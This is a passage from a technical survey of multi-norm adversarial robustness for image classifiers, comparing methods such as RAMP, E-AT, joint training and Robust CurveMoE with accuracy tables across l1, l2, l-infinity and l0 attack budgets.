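| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
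| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Max | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The methods rank in the same order by union accuracy at both sets of budgets, but RAMP's lead over E-AT grows from 3.7 to 11.6 points. E-AT does badly at the second set because it skips the l2 attack and the l2 budget of 1.5 is far above the 0.61 that the linear calculation covers. But its clean accuracy is 9 points higher than RAMP's.

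S2O added 0.8 and 0.4 points to RAMP's union accuracy. These gains may be due to chance, since union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points when Croce and Hein repeated a short E-AT run with five random seeds.

The budgets also determine which norm limits union accuracy. It is l1 at the first set of budgets and l2 at the second, while in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 table it is l-infinity for every multi-norm method. The limiting norm can affect which model is best. Croce and Hein applied E-AT to ResNet-50s that already resisted either l-infinity or l2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, where l-infinity was the limiting norm, the l-infinity-trained network had the higher union accuracy afterward, 43.4% against 41.7%. On ImageNet, where l1 was the limiting norm, the l2-trained network did better, with 23.1% against 21.7%.

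### Other results from 2026

Yan and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, sampling either l1 or l-infinity for each batch, with the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The table compares this joint training with l-infinity training for a small convolutional network and a vision transformer (ViT-B), both trained with the standard SGD optimizer:

| Network | Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
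|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | l-infinity | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Joint | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |
| ViT-B | l-infinity | 64.65% | 30.97% | 50.42% | 32.59% | 28.10% |
| ViT-B | Joint | 66.35% | 29.64% | 52.69% | 44.78% | 29.62% |

Joint training added 32 points of union accuracy to the convolutional network but only 1.5 to the transformer, which already resisted l1 attacks fairly well after l-infinity training. A larger transformer gained similarly little. Other transformers may differ, since two l-infinity-trained ones that Croce and Hein tested on ImageNet kept only about 3% accuracy under l1 attack.

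Joint training of a WideResNet-34-20 took 51 hours and 59 minutes, only 12 minutes longer than l-infinity training. But multi-norm robustness can drop sharply late in training. When Yan and colleagues trained the same architecture with Muon, a newer optimizer, union accuracy fell from 39.15% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the end. Accuracy under l1 attack collapsed, while clean accuracy rose by 10 points and l-infinity accuracy fell by only 2 points.

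Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions and a small "router" picks one version for each input. They first train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks, with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_\infty$. A curve then connects the two:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_\infty, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

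Every point on this curve is a complete network. Zhang and Wang use MSD to train the midpoint parameters $\omega$ so that networks all along the curve resist the three kinds of attack. They then pick the networks that do best on clean images and under each attack, excluding any whose lowest robust accuracy is more than 2 points below the best on the curve. These networks supply the alternative versions of three layers, and all inputs share the other layers. A final round of training adjusts the alternative layers and the router.

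They compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. The budgets for l-infinity, l2 and l1 were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 15.86% |
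| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 19.71% | 36.48% | 28.40% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | 39.65% |

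Robust CurveMoE had the best result in every column, but it takes a lot of training. On CIFAR-100, the two starting networks each take 150 passes through the data, the curve takes 50, and the final round takes another 50.

The union figures are probably too high, because an attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an l-infinity attack that steers inputs to the l1 expert and makes that expert misclassify them. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 14.58%. If the attack stayed within 8/255, the true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is lower than that of ERMC and MSD. On ImageNet-100, the attack reduced accuracy to 38.18%, still slightly above both methods.

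The rule that excludes unbalanced networks has a limit of 2 points. Relaxing it to 10 raised l-infinity accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 47.53% under AutoAttack, but lowered it to 15.67% under the attack on the router.

### Unions that include l0

Most of this work covers l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, but some covers fewer. For example, in a version of Generalist, Wang and colleagues combine networks trained against l-infinity and l2 attacks.

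Maini and colleagues chose l1 over l0 because an l1 attacker with the same numerical budget is stronger. Each input value can change by at most 1, so any change to 12 values has an l1 size of at most 12. But an l1 budget of 12 doesn't cover the 20-pixel attacks used on CIFAR-10.

Schott and colleagues included l0 in their 2018 work on MNIST. Their classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the input, without adversarial training. The attack budgets were 0.3 for l-infinity, 1.5 for l2 and 12 pixels for l0. The basic version kept 80% accuracy under l2 attacks and 78% under l0 attacks, but only 8% under l-infinity attacks. A version that first turned each pixel black or white kept 77% under l-infinity and 82% under l0, but 39% under l2. Union accuracy was therefore at most 8% for the basic version and 39%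 for the black-and-white version. Croce and Hein note that a stronger attack later reduced the l0 figures.

Yu and colleagues' joint training on event-camera data included an l0 budget, which limited the number of moved spikes, but joint training gave worse results than training on a single budget.

Croce and Hein also tested multi-norm models against l0 attacks, which the models had not been trained on. WideResNet-28-10s trained with E-AT and avg kept 39.5% and 39.7% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for an l1-trained network. MSD kept 36.9% and max 35.1%. Adding l2 and l-infinity attacks to l1 training therefore reduced robustness to l0 attacks only slightly.

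The same test included seven other unfamiliar attacks, such as patches, altered borders and artificial snow. When the attacker could choose any of the eight, E-AT kept 15.9% accuracy and the l1-trained network kept 8.6%.

### When a union is the wrong goal

If the attacker can make only one kind of change, multi-norm training is somewhat less accurate than training against that kind alone. In Croce and Hein's table, l1 training gives 59.5% robust accuracy against l1 attacks and 85.9% clean accuracy, compared with 53.0% and 81.9% for E-AT. Against l2 attacks, avg almost matches the robust accuracy of l2 training, but its clean accuracy is 4 points lower.

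The same difference appears after short fine-tuning of a larger network. An l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 70.2% accuracy under l1 attack after three passes of l1 training, and 58.3% after the same number of passes of E-AT.

A single budget is clearly better for malware detectors with binary features. An l-infinity budget allows an attacker to flip either no features or all of them, so adding it to the union would either change nothing or remove any limit on the attack.

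A union can also be too narrow, because it includes only attacks that make one kind of change to each input. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split the budget between two kinds. Mixing l1 and l-infinity changes lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 max model only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect on models trained on those two attacks, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.
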